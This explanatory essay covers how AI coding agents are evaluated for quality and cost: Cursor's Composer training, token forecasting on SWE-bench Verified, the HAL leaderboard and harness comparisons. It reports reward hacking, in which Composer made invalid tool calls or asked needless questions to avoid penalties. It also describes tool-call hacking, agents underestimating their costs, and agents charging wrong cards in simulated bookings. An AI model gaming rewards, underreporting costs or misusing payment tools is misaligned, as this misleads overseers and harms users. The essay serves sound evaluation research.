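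In one such test, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations and dropped it because the effect on quality was negligible. In another, it removed a search tool that finds code by meaning, to see where agents needed it most. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (2026) that these experiments catch work that passes an automatic grader but is worse for the user.

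Random assignment doesn't help if a new version changes the signal without improving the work. An agent that proposes only small, safe edits may have a higher keep rate than one that attempts the whole task. Cursor also compares models by cost per commit, which has a similar weakness. In July 2026 it reported $12.69 for Claude Fable 5 and $7.34 for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures would be comparable to a cost per success only if the commits contained similar amounts of finished work. An agent could lower its figure by splitting the same work into more commits.

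### When a measure becomes a target

Cursor uses the same kind of signals to train its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts the model. The process takes about five hours, including a check against the company's benchmarks.

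At first, Cursor threw out any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer therefore received no penalty for those examples, and it learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Throwing the examples out seems reasonable, since an invalid call is weak evidence of how well the model writes code.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of:

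0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A broken call scored 0, which was better than the −0.4 for an honest attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If each one scored −1, the honest attempt would be the better choice.

The mistake was leaving failures out of the denominator, as when a completion rate ignores crashed runs. This makes a reported number misleading, and in training it also changes how the model behaves.

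Composer learned to exploit another gap in its reward for editing code. It wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave it an incentive to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward. The keep rate alone might not have revealed the problem, because it covers only edits the agent proposes.

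Both are examples of reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when training involves real users, because users complain if the work isn't done. That is partly right, but both problems arose during training on real use, and complaints help only if the company's rules turn them into penalties.

In a live experiment with Composer 1.5, the training increased the share of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13% and cut response time by 10.3%. The experiment involved real users, but the first two measures closely resemble what the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence of better work than an independent test would be. Cursor's model router has the same problem, because the company trained it to maximise user satisfaction and then advertised it mainly with satisfaction scores and costs.

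Penalising broken calls doesn't guarantee that a model uses its tools properly. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes "tool-call hacking" in agents that search for information. Their training rewards correctly formatted calls and correct final answers, and they can get both rewards while ignoring what the tools return. Such an agent could have a tool error rate of zero. To catch this, a tester would have to check whether the answer depends on the search results, for example by changing the results and seeing whether the answer changes.

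Jain recommends looking for consistent movement across several measures instead of optimising one. In Composer's case, a falling edit rate revealed a problem that the reward did not capture. This approach works best when at least some of the measures are not used in training.

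## Token use on SWE-bench Verified: measured cost against forecast cost

A company deciding whether to give a task to an agent wants to know the cost beforehand, but the provider's token counts are available only after a run ends. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded how many tokens agents used on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and asked the agents to forecast the number.

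The study covered eight models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model attempted every task four times, for 16,000 runs in total, all in the open-source harness OpenHands. These models are now about a year old or older, so their exact token counts are a poor guide to those of current agents, but tokens add up in the same way.

### Why input tokens pile up

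The coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a typical chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a model answering a single coding question. Most of the difference was input, because the harness sends the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds d tokens to the conversation, the model reads d tokens in the first turn, 2d in the second and nd in the nth:

total input = d + 2d + … + nd = d × n(n + 1) / 2

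With d = 1,000, the totals are:

| Turns | Tokens added to the conversation | Input tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 55,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 210,000 |
| 40 | 40,000 | 820,000 |
| 80 | 80,000 | 3,240,000 |

Doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the input. Bai and colleagues call this growth "exponential", but it is quadratic, which is slower.

Real runs also start with a long prompt. If the first turn reads P tokens and each later turn adds d, the total input over n turns is nP + d × n(n − 1) / 2. In Mia Li's seven-turn flight change, P was 4,600, so the opening text accounted for 32,200 of the 41,700 input tokens. In a 40-turn coding run with the same opening and 1,000 new tokens per turn, the opening would account for 184,000 tokens and the growing history for 780,000. A harness that summarises or deletes old messages can slow this growth.

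The number of input tokens a piece of text adds to a run also depends on when it enters the conversation. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for joining two parts of a run: each token that the first part leaves in the conversation adds one input token to every model call in the second. Suppose an agent opens a 5,000-token file in turn 5 of a 40-turn run. The model reads the file again in each of the 35 remaining turns, which adds 175,000 input tokens. If the agent opens it in turn 35, the file adds only 25,000. Someone who knew exactly which files the agent would read, but not when, could still forecast the total badly.

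Input makes up most of the tokens, but whether it also makes up most of the cost depends on the prices. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest part of both tokens and cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens that Kimi K3 processed but 51.1% of the cost. The dollar figures from Bai and colleagues need some care because their appendix lists GPT-5's cached input at a tenth of the ordinary input price, but the formula below it uses a fifth. This discrepancy doesn't affect their token counts.

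### How much the same task can vary

When the same agent ran the same task four times, the largest token count was on average about twice the smallest, which is the difference a user would normally see. The most extreme difference, among thousands of combinations of model and task, was a factor of 30.

The ratio of highest to lowest cost also grows with the number of runs, since each extra run is another chance of an extreme value. Smékal, who repeated each setting 15 times, used a measure without this problem, the geometric standard deviation. Its median was 1.34, so if a run typically costs $1, about two thirds of runs cost between $0.75 (1 / 1.34) and $1.34. This result is close to a twofold difference between the highest and lowest costs. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most expensive of four runs with this spread would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as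 the cheapest.

Runs that used more tokens didn't reliably succeed more often. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task from cheapest to most expensive, which removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited files.

Cutting off runs that use many tokens can reduce the number of tasks solved. Such a run may be long because the agent got stuck, but stopping it doesn't solve the task. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* by imposing token limits on small program-repair tasks. Without a limit, their main agent used an average of 10,088 tokens per run and solved 73.5% of the tasks. With a limit of 1,532 tokens, it solved 53.5%. Tokens per solved task fell from 13,720 to 1,179,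 so the limited agent looks almost 12 times better on that measure despite solving far fewer tasks. The limit was severe, and a looser one might reduce the solve rate less.

Human estimates of difficulty also predict token use only weakly. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for each task. Bai and colleagues ranked the tasks by these estimates and by token use, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

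Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the models that used fewer tokens weren't simply stopping early on hard problems. On the 100 tasks that none of them solved, GPT-5 used less than 0.5 million more tokens than on the tasks that all eight solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. Forecasting Kimi K2's cost would therefore require a good estimate of whether it will fail.

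### Asking agents to forecast their own use

An agent seems well placed to forecast its own token use, because it can inspect the code, knows which tools it has, and runs on the same model that will do the work. Bai and colleagues gave each agent a task from SWE-bench Verified and told it to estimate how many tokens it would need to fix the problem, without attempting the fix. The agent could search the repository, read files and run existing tests before giving its estimate.

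The agent then had to return separate forecasts for input and output tokens, a breakdown by phase of the work and a confidence between 0 and 1. The instructions prohibited rounding to hundreds or thousands and included a worked example, in which an agent investigates a bug in comparing version numbers and forecasts 1,268,500 tokens with a confidence of 0.82. Each model made three forecasts for every task, for a total of 12,000 across all models.

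The highest correlation between forecast and recorded token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Its square is 0.15, so even after the best straight-line correction, these forecasts would account for only about 15% of the variation between tasks. The highest correlation for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi K2. For most models, input was harder to forecast than output, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the others on both. Chance variation in single runs can't fully explain these results, because Bai and colleagues averaged token use over the four runs of each task.

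Correlation also doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. An agent that always forecast a tenth of its real use would have a correlation of 1. Bai and colleagues plotted forecasts against recorded use and found that every model underestimated both input and output tokens. The input forecasts stayed within a narrow range even when the real figures ran into the millions. Multiplying every forecast by a fixed number can't correct this, because a number large enough for the long runs would be too large for the short ones.

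The growth of input may explain the low forecasts. In the table above, an agent that correctly predicted 40 turns with 1,000 new tokens each, but counted each token only once, would forecast 40,000 input tokens instead of 820,000. The worked example did not cause the low forecasts. Without it, most models no longer followed the instructions, and the two that did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated by even more. Their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

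The forecasts also cost money to produce. A forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task itself with GPT-5.2 and 32% as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, it cost more than twice as much as the task, so running the task and reading the actual token use from the log would have cost less.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found the same bias in five newer models. The researchers asked the models at every turn how much of a budget they still needed, in four settings that included SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high, even though the models could see how the work was going. Nabi and colleagues compare this bias to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate the time and cost of their own projects.

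Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for a range that should contain the true token total 90% of the time. The ranges agents gave before the run started contained it only 52.7% of the time. The researchers' forecasting program, which learned from recorded runs, reached 82.0%, but its ranges were on average more than twice as wide (752,500 tokens against 354,300). A wide range is less convenient for planning, but it better reflects what is known at that point.

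Even this program had little advantage before a run began. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, its average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own forecast. Across all the tests, it was slightly worse at the start than the best competing method. Once a run was under way, the program could use the recorded token counts and tool results. In the same example, its average error fell to 80,000 tokens, and the agent's fell to 126,000. The errors fell partly because less of the run was left to forecast, but the gap between the two methods also grew, from 8,000 tokens to 46,000.

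### Starting from one measured run

Smékal instead used a single run of a task to forecast its cost under other conditions. The study covered only five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 in total. Each task had 12 descriptions, which ranged from raw test output to a full specification and included one that gave the solution. The model worked from each description at three levels of thinking effort, with 15 repeats of each combination.

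Cutting the full specification down to a short user story raised the average cost by 29.7%, with a 90% interval from 5.1% to 58.7%. The increase was 13% on one task and 115% on another. The shorter description had no measurable effect on the success rate, and none of the descriptions made costs more or less variable between identical runs. A forecast based on a full specification can therefore be too low if someone describes the same task more briefly.

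To forecast costs, Smékal first used four of the tasks to estimate the relative cost of each combination of description and effort. He then did one probe run on the remaining task to see whether that task was cheap or expensive overall. Runs at maximum effort cost about 4.8 times as much as runs at low effort, so if a low-effort probe cost $0.11, the forecast for the same description at maximum effort would be about $0.53.

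| Probe runs | Cost of the probes | Median forecast error | Forecasts within 50% of the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | 25% |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% |

The first probe made by far the biggest difference. After one probe, a budget had to be 1.9 times the forecast to cover the true average cost in 90% of cases, so a careful user would set aside about $1.00 for the run forecast at $0.53.

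Smékal also reports that one probe raised the forecast's correlation with the cost of individual runs from 0.08 to 0.72, and compares this with the 0.39 that Bai and colleagues found. This comparison favors the probe. Smékal's five tasks had median costs from $0.11 to $1.16, so a single run was enough to tell the cheap ones from the expensive ones. Most of the 500 tasks in Bai and colleagues' study were probably harder to separate by cost, and the agents there had to forecast without running the task at all.

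Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks in at least 98% of its runs, so the probe would usually finish the job, and someone who only needed the bug fixed would no longer need the forecast. The method is more useful for work that a company repeats many times, or when it wants to compare several settings before choosing one.

### Why a total is easier to forecast than a single run

A company with hundreds of tasks only needs to know their total cost, in which unusually cheap runs partly offset unusually expensive ones.

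Smékal's spread of 1.34 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30% of the average cost. For N independent runs with the same expected cost, the standard deviation of the total, as a share of that total, is:

30% / √N

The table applies this to runs that cost $1 on average. The last column assumes every forecast is 40% too low, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Runs | Expected total | Typical random error | Error from forecasts 40% too low |
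|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| 100 | $100 | $3 | $40 |
| 500 | $500 | $7 | $200 |

Adding up 500 of an agent's forecasts shrinks the random error from 30% of the total to a little over 1%, but the bias stays at 40%. The total is therefore still inaccurate if the forecasts all tend to be too low.

The random errors in this table apply when the company already knows the average cost. For new tasks, it has to estimate that average from a sample, and costs vary much more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task. Suppose the standard deviation between tasks is as large as the average cost. A forecast for one new task would then typically be off by about 100%. A random sample of 100 tasks would give the average cost to within about 10%, and chance differences among the next 400 tasks would add an independent error of 5%. The forecast for those 400 tasks would therefore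 be off by about 11% (√(10² + 5²)), which is accurate enough for most budgets.

To forecast cost, the sample has to resemble the tasks to come. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) used recorded runs to examine the popular shortcut of testing agents mainly on tasks of medium difficulty because these distinguish agents best. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, this shortcut underestimated the cost of the full set by 20.4%, so a sample that is good for ranking agents can still predict cost poorly. The same problem arises if the requests in the sample are written more carefully than those in real work.

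### The case against estimated values

These results give three reasons to report recorded values whenever they exist.

Estimates are often biased, usually in the agent's favor. The agents underestimated their token use, and the developers in METR's study overestimated how much time AI had saved them. Collecting more forecasts doesn't correct the bias, because they err in the same direction.

A single forecast also doesn't show how much token use varies between runs. The agent could forecast 800,000 tokens for a task whether its runs would use between 700,000 and 900,000 or between 200,000 and 3 million. Asking the agent for several forecasts shows only how much the forecasts vary. Four recorded runs would give at least a rough idea of the variation between runs.

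The errors also differ by model, so estimates are especially risky for comparing agents. Suppose agent A forecasts 600,000 tokens per task and uses 2 million, while agent B forecasts 800,000 and uses 1 million. A buyer who compared the forecasts would choose A and pay for twice as many tokens. The ranking would have held if both agents had underestimated by the same proportion, but the results of Bai and colleagues give no reason to expect that.

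The same objections apply to simulated results. In *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025) propose 11 measures, including completion rate, the share of steps taken without human help, and business value per dollar. Several of these are sensible. To test the measures, they compared four agent designs on 3,000 tasks in fields such as healthcare and law. A "Hybrid" design performed best, with a completion rate of 88.8%.

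The researchers chose an average and a spread for each design, based on published work and expert advice, and a program generated random results from them, so no agent performed any of these tasks. They gave one design, ReAct, an average completion rate of 82% and an average time of 180 seconds. After adjustments for the difficulty of each field, its results were 79.3% and 201 seconds. It improved by exactly 22 percentage points in all five fields after seeing a few examples, which would be surprising in real data.

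AlShikh and colleagues disclose that they used a simulation and call for tests with real agents, but they also conclude that the simulation demonstrates the advantages of the Hybrid design and report a statistical test with p < 0.0001. That test can only confirm that they entered different numbers for the four designs. The simulation is a reasonable check that the formulas can be calculated, but it provides no evidence about which agent a company should buy.

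A proxy, a recorded number that stands in for another quantity, can cause similar trouble. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from real customer-support tickets for cloud computing services and defines "latency", which normally means waiting time, as the number of output tokens. On tasks without tools, GPT-5 had a latency of 2,234 tokens and GPT-4o had 251.

The token counts are measured, but they are only estimates of waiting time. If one service writes 200 tokens per second and another writes 50, a 1,000-token answer from the first takes five seconds and a 500-token answer from the second takes ten, so the customer waits longer for the answer with the lower "latency". The count also leaves out the time the model spends reading the input and the time tools take to respond. Yu and colleagues average it only over steps the agent handled successfully, so a long,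 useless answer isn't included.

Using tokens here is defensible. The benchmark replays recorded tool results instead of calling live systems, so it couldn't have measured the real waiting time for tools. Token counts also don't change when a server is busy. The same numbers would be good measurements if they were called "output tokens per successful step".

### When an estimate is the right tool

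A budget set before a run has to rely on an estimate. The best basis is a random sample of measured runs with the same model, harness and kind of request. A useful budget also includes a range, like the one given by Smékal's factor of 1.9, and specifies whether it covers a single run or the total for many. An agent's own forecast may still be good enough to flag a task as probably expensive and ask the user for approval, the use Bai and colleagues suggest.

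If a budget based on low forecasts becomes a hard limit, it will stop runs that would have succeeded. Telling the agent about the limit doesn't seem to prevent this. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, agents that knew their limit solved 57.9% of the tasks, while agents that received an unrelated sentence of similar length solved 60.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that received no extra sentence solved 53.5%, so without the unrelated-sentence group, the researchers might have concluded that announcing the budget helped.

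Estimates made during a run can also give early warning of failure. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model predicted it couldn't finish would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But the warnings often came late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

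Early stopping saves money only if the tokens it saves are worth more than the monitoring and the lost runs that would have succeeded. *StopLoss* (2026) tested a cheap monitor trained to recognise failing runs. On one set of SWE-bench Verified runs, it kept 99.0% of the successful runs and reduced the cost per success by 4.5%. General-purpose GPT models used as monitors raised the cost per success because their repeated judgments cost more than they saved. The trained monitor saved up to 31% on a set of more expensive tasks, where stopping a failing run saves more.

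Restarting a run that looks bad is less promising. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared restarting runs based on predictions with restarting the same share at random, under the same token limit. Using predictions raised the success rate by at most 1.98 percentage points. The gain came from choosing which tasks to stop working on, not from distinguishing bad attempts from good ones at the same task.

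## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: accuracy and cost reported together

Buyers need an agent's accuracy and cost from the same runs, because a cheap agent may fail too often to be worth buying and an accurate one may cost more than the work is worth. In 2025, most agent leaderboards gave only accuracy, their usual name for the task completion rate. Researchers led by a group at Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to report the two together. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which first appeared in October 2025 and was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

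The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of about $1.84 each. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old, so these 2025 scores are a poor guide to what to buy today.

### How HAL records costs

Connecting an agent to a new benchmark used to take up to a week of work, because each benchmark came with its own software. HAL asks the agent's developer for a single Python function, `run`, which takes a task as input and returns answers. The agent can use any model, tools and control logic inside that function. A run then goes through these steps:

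1. HAL copies the task's files and the agent's code to a separate container or virtual machine.
2. It calls `run` and waits for the answer, up to a time limit if the benchmark has one.
3. A logging tool records every call to a model, with its settings and token counts, and labels it with the task's ID.
4. The benchmark's own verifier scores the answer.
5. HAL multiplies the token counts by list prices and adds up the cost.

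The paper calls this whole system the "HAL harness", but it is separate from the harness around each model.

HAL logs the calls themselves, so it doesn't depend on agents to report their own costs. It calculates the dollar figures using prices from 24 September 2025. The figures for SWE-Agent, one of the coding harnesses, are too high because it reused cached input, which HAL counted at full price. HAL also recorded times, but Kapoor and colleagues don't trust them because running hundreds of machines in parallel caused delays that a single user wouldn't have.

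### The Pareto frontier

One agent dominates another if it is more accurate and costs no more, or if it costs less and is at least as accurate. The agents that no other agent dominates form the Pareto frontier. Any other agent is a bad choice for a buyer who cares only about accuracy and cost.

ScienceAgentBench, one of the nine benchmarks, has 102 tasks in which an agent writes programs to analyse scientific data. The table shows seven of the twelve configurations that Kapoor and colleagues ran in the benchmark's own harness. Each cost covers all 102 tasks.

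| Model | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per success | On HAL's frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | $0.19 | $0.01 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | $2.09 | $0.13 | No |
| o4-mini, low effort | 27.4% | $3.95 | $0.14 | Yes |
| o4-mini, high effort | 27.4% | $11.18 | $0.40 | No |
| o3 | 33.3% | $11.69 | $0.34 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | $18.26 | $0.59 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 27.4% | $33.37 | $1.19 | No |

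GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are off the frontier because o3 was both cheaper and more accurate. DeepSeek V3 is a less obvious case, since no single agent dominates it. HAL excludes it because a buyer could do better by dividing the tasks at random between Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini. To spend the same $2.09, the buyer would send o4-mini this share of them:

(2.09 − 0.19) / (3.95 − 0.19) ≈ 0.51

The expected accuracy would be:

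0.49 × 12.8% + 0.51 × 27.4% ≈ 20%

That beats DeepSeek V3's 15.7%. HAL therefore joins the best agents with straight lines to form a convex hull, and counts only the agents at its corners.

The frontier also shows the cost of extra accuracy, which the cost per success does not. Moving from o4-mini at low effort to o3 solves six more tasks for another $7.74, or $1.29 per additional success, although o3's average cost per success is only $0.34. Ranking by cost per success would put Gemini 2.0 Flash first, even though it failed 89 of the 102 tasks.

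Kapoor and colleagues use this benchmark to argue that a cheaper model can match an expensive one. They write that o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, and that o4-mini was about five times cheaper. On their leaderboard, o4-mini solved slightly fewer tasks than GPT-5 (28 against 31) and cost 4.6 times less. The claim is still fair, because the gap is only three percentage points, and with one run of 102 tasks per model, even a gap of six could easily be chance.

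The same uncertainty applies to the frontier, because o3's lead over o4-mini is also only six points and a second run could push o3 off it. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most configurations. Where they had several runs, the leaderboard shows the best one, which favours agents that were run more often.

On average across the nine benchmarks, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it seven times, GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort four times each, and Claude Opus 4.1 once. When Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier three times. Prices change quickly (o3's had fallen by 80% since its release), and a price cut can move an agent onto the frontier without changing how it works. If a leaderboard's maintainers keep the token counts, they can recalculate costs without new runs.

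### The same model in different harnesses

HAL ran most of the models in two harnesses on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. One, SeeAct, chooses its actions from screenshots, and the other, Browser-Use, controls the browser through an automation library.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| o3 | 39.0%, $259 | 29.0%, $372 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3%, $271 | 36.3%, $237 |
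| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3%, $292 | 38.3%, $926 |

Kapoor and colleagues highlight that Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct, for nearly the same accuracy. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. With the same model, Browser-Use cost 6.4 times as much as SeeAct for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.3 times as much for GPT-5.

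Which model scored higher also depended on the harness. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost six points in SeeAct and lost by eight in Browser-Use. If both models had been tested in only one of these harnesses, the gap would have seemed to come from the models alone.

HAL also compared specialised harnesses with a generalist one that uses the same tools for every benchmark. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually less accurate. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini at low effort solved 27 in SWE-Agent for $259 and 3 in the generalist harness for $87. The generalist harness cost $29 per solved task, compared with at most $9.60 for SWE-Agent, whose costs HAL overstates. o3 solved 23 tasks in SWE-Agent and none in the generalist harness, where it cost $586.

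### Harness effects in 2026

More recent tests of popular harnesses have found smaller differences in accuracy, but the cost differences remain. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, compares three coding harnesses, Codex, Claude Code and Pi, on 64 tasks with two open-weight models. imec ran the models on rented graphics processors, so its cost is the hourly rent multiplied by the time taken.

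With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved 33 tasks for $22.80, while Claude Code and Pi each solved 32 for about $45. Codex finished in 1.26 hours, while the others each took 2.48. Codex sent the model 192 million input tokens, compared with 480 million for Claude Code. With the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, the three harnesses cost between about $9 and $10.26, so the saving from Codex depended heavily on the model. imec reports the GLM costs as $0.35 and $0.70 per resolved task, but it divided by all 64 tasks. Dividing by only the solved tasks gives $0.69 for Codex and $1.41 for the other two.

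*The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of similar size from a new harness, which cut the cost per task by 41%, from $0.21 to $0.12. The study ran 22 business tasks on six models in two harnesses. The cost fell for every model, by between 33% and 61%. The median time fell from 48 to 27 seconds, and the average quality score from judges went from 0.78 to 0.81, which the paper treats as no change.

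The researchers work for Writer, which makes the new harness, and they compared it with Writer's previous one. The old harness resent about 49 kilobytes of instructions at every turn and cut text out of the middle of long conversations. The result is good evidence that Writer improved its product, but a company that already uses an efficient harness shouldn't expect to save 41%.

Tokens per task fell by 38% with the new harness, so most of the reported saving seems to come from using fewer tokens, and little from cheaper cached tokens. Quality fell in 7 of the 48 combinations of model and skill, all on the three smaller models. Ali and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's original score and its gain from the new harness, but this is based on only six models, so it is a hypothesis to test on others.

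Some harness differences disappear when testers repeat the runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports two runs of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in each of Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, all six totals were between 348 and 355. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the other, so a ranking based on the first run alone would have been noise.

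### ShellBench: 94 combinations of model and harness

The largest of these comparisons is *ShellBench*, by Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026). Its 100 tasks are everyday requests, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, based on patterns in more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants. Each task starts with a messy collection of files, some of them outdated or contradictory. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety. A language model judges this for 90 of the tasks.

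The November 2026 version covered 53,100 runs of 12 models. The December version has 19 models and five harnesses, with one combination missing, and runs each task three times at three levels of reasoning effort:

(19 × 5 − 1) × 100 × 3 × 3 = 84,600 runs

These are the average pass rates and estimated costs per run for the three models with the highest overall scores:

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
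|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3%, $0.60 | 64.7%, $0.86 | 62.4%, $1.94 | 55.4%, $1.27 | 64.7%, $0.83 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0%, $0.71 | 65.3%, $0.81 | 60.0%, $0.93 | 63.0%, $0.82 | 60.0%, $0.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6%, $0.10 | 64.7%, $0.15 | 63.0%, $0.33 | 53.2%, $0.21 | 63.6%, $0.15 |

GPT-6 Astra cost more than three times as much in OpenClaw as in Pi and passed slightly less often. The top of the accuracy-cost frontier is also as expensive as it was in 2025. GPT-6 Astra in Pi cost four times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol in Hermes and scored 0.6 points higher, a difference too small to rely on.

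Across the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the best and worst models in a given harness were typically 47.9 points apart, compared with 8.3 points between the best and worst harnesses for a given model. The model appears to matter far more than the harness partly because the list includes some weak models that a buyer would never consider. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gaps were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. Koc and colleagues warn that choosing those five by score itself narrows the gap between them.

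No harness was best for every model. Claude Code was the worst of the five for GPT-6 Astra and the best for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the harnesses' averages across all 18 models ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7%. imec's result is compatible with this, because a test with 64 tasks could easily have missed a difference of eight points.

Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in the test, but OpenClaw came third on average and was the most expensive harness for all three models in the table. The costs are partly estimated. The token counts come from the runs, but the researchers had to assume which input tokens the providers had cached.

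### Does more reasoning effort help?

Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort lowered accuracy in 17 cases, left it unchanged in 4 and raised it in 15. The average change was a gain of about 0.4 points. In their abstract, they describe it as surprising that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but it did so in slightly fewer than half of these cases, and failed to improve accuracy in 21 of the 36.

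That average hides large differences in both accuracy and cost:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, lower → higher effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, programming-olympiad problems | 30.9% → 58.0% | $21 → $44 |
| o4-mini, ScienceAgentBench | 27.4% → 27.4% | $4 → $11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, research questions (GAIA) | 37.0% → 35.8% | $415 → $114 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, τ-bench airline | 54.0% → 32.0% | $180 → $140 |

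More reasoning effort sometimes made a run cheaper. One possible reason is that a model that plans better takes fewer turns and so rereads its history less often, though it may also give up sooner. The effort settings also differ between models. The Claude models were tested with no extended reasoning and with a budget of 4,096 tokens, while o4-mini was tested at "low" and "high", which OpenAI doesn't define in tokens.

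In ShellBench, 18 of 19 models scored higher at their highest effort than at their lowest, and the average gain across all 19 was about 9 points. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, moving from fifth place to first. Because the tasks differ from HAL's, comparing the two studies doesn't directly measure progress, but the 2025 finding clearly doesn't hold generally for current models.

The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, which lost 4.1 points. Most of the loss came from Pi, where its score fell from 61.3% to 46.0%. In 13.7% of its Pi runs, it failed every criterion, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. Some of the apparent harm from extra effort may therefore come from a fault in how the model and harness worked together.

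### What the logs revealed

An agent can score zero because it made an honest mistake, did something destructive or never got a working connection. To tell these cases apart, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search trajectories for behaviour the user describes. They applied it to 2,184 runs on four benchmarks.

The most serious discovery was a data leak in a harness from the official τ-bench code. The harness gives the model sample conversations to learn from, and the sample file contained tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this harness and had to discard every score. They could not have identified the leak from the accuracy or cost figures.

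The runs with that harness also included serious booking errors. Claude Opus 4.1 paid for a flight with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the charge. GPT-5 also used the wrong payment method in one run. In another, the agent charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000. The customers were simulated, and because of the leaked examples, these runs can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. But a verifier gives an agent that misuses a card the same zero as one that declines to book, and the Pareto frontier doesn't account for the harm either.

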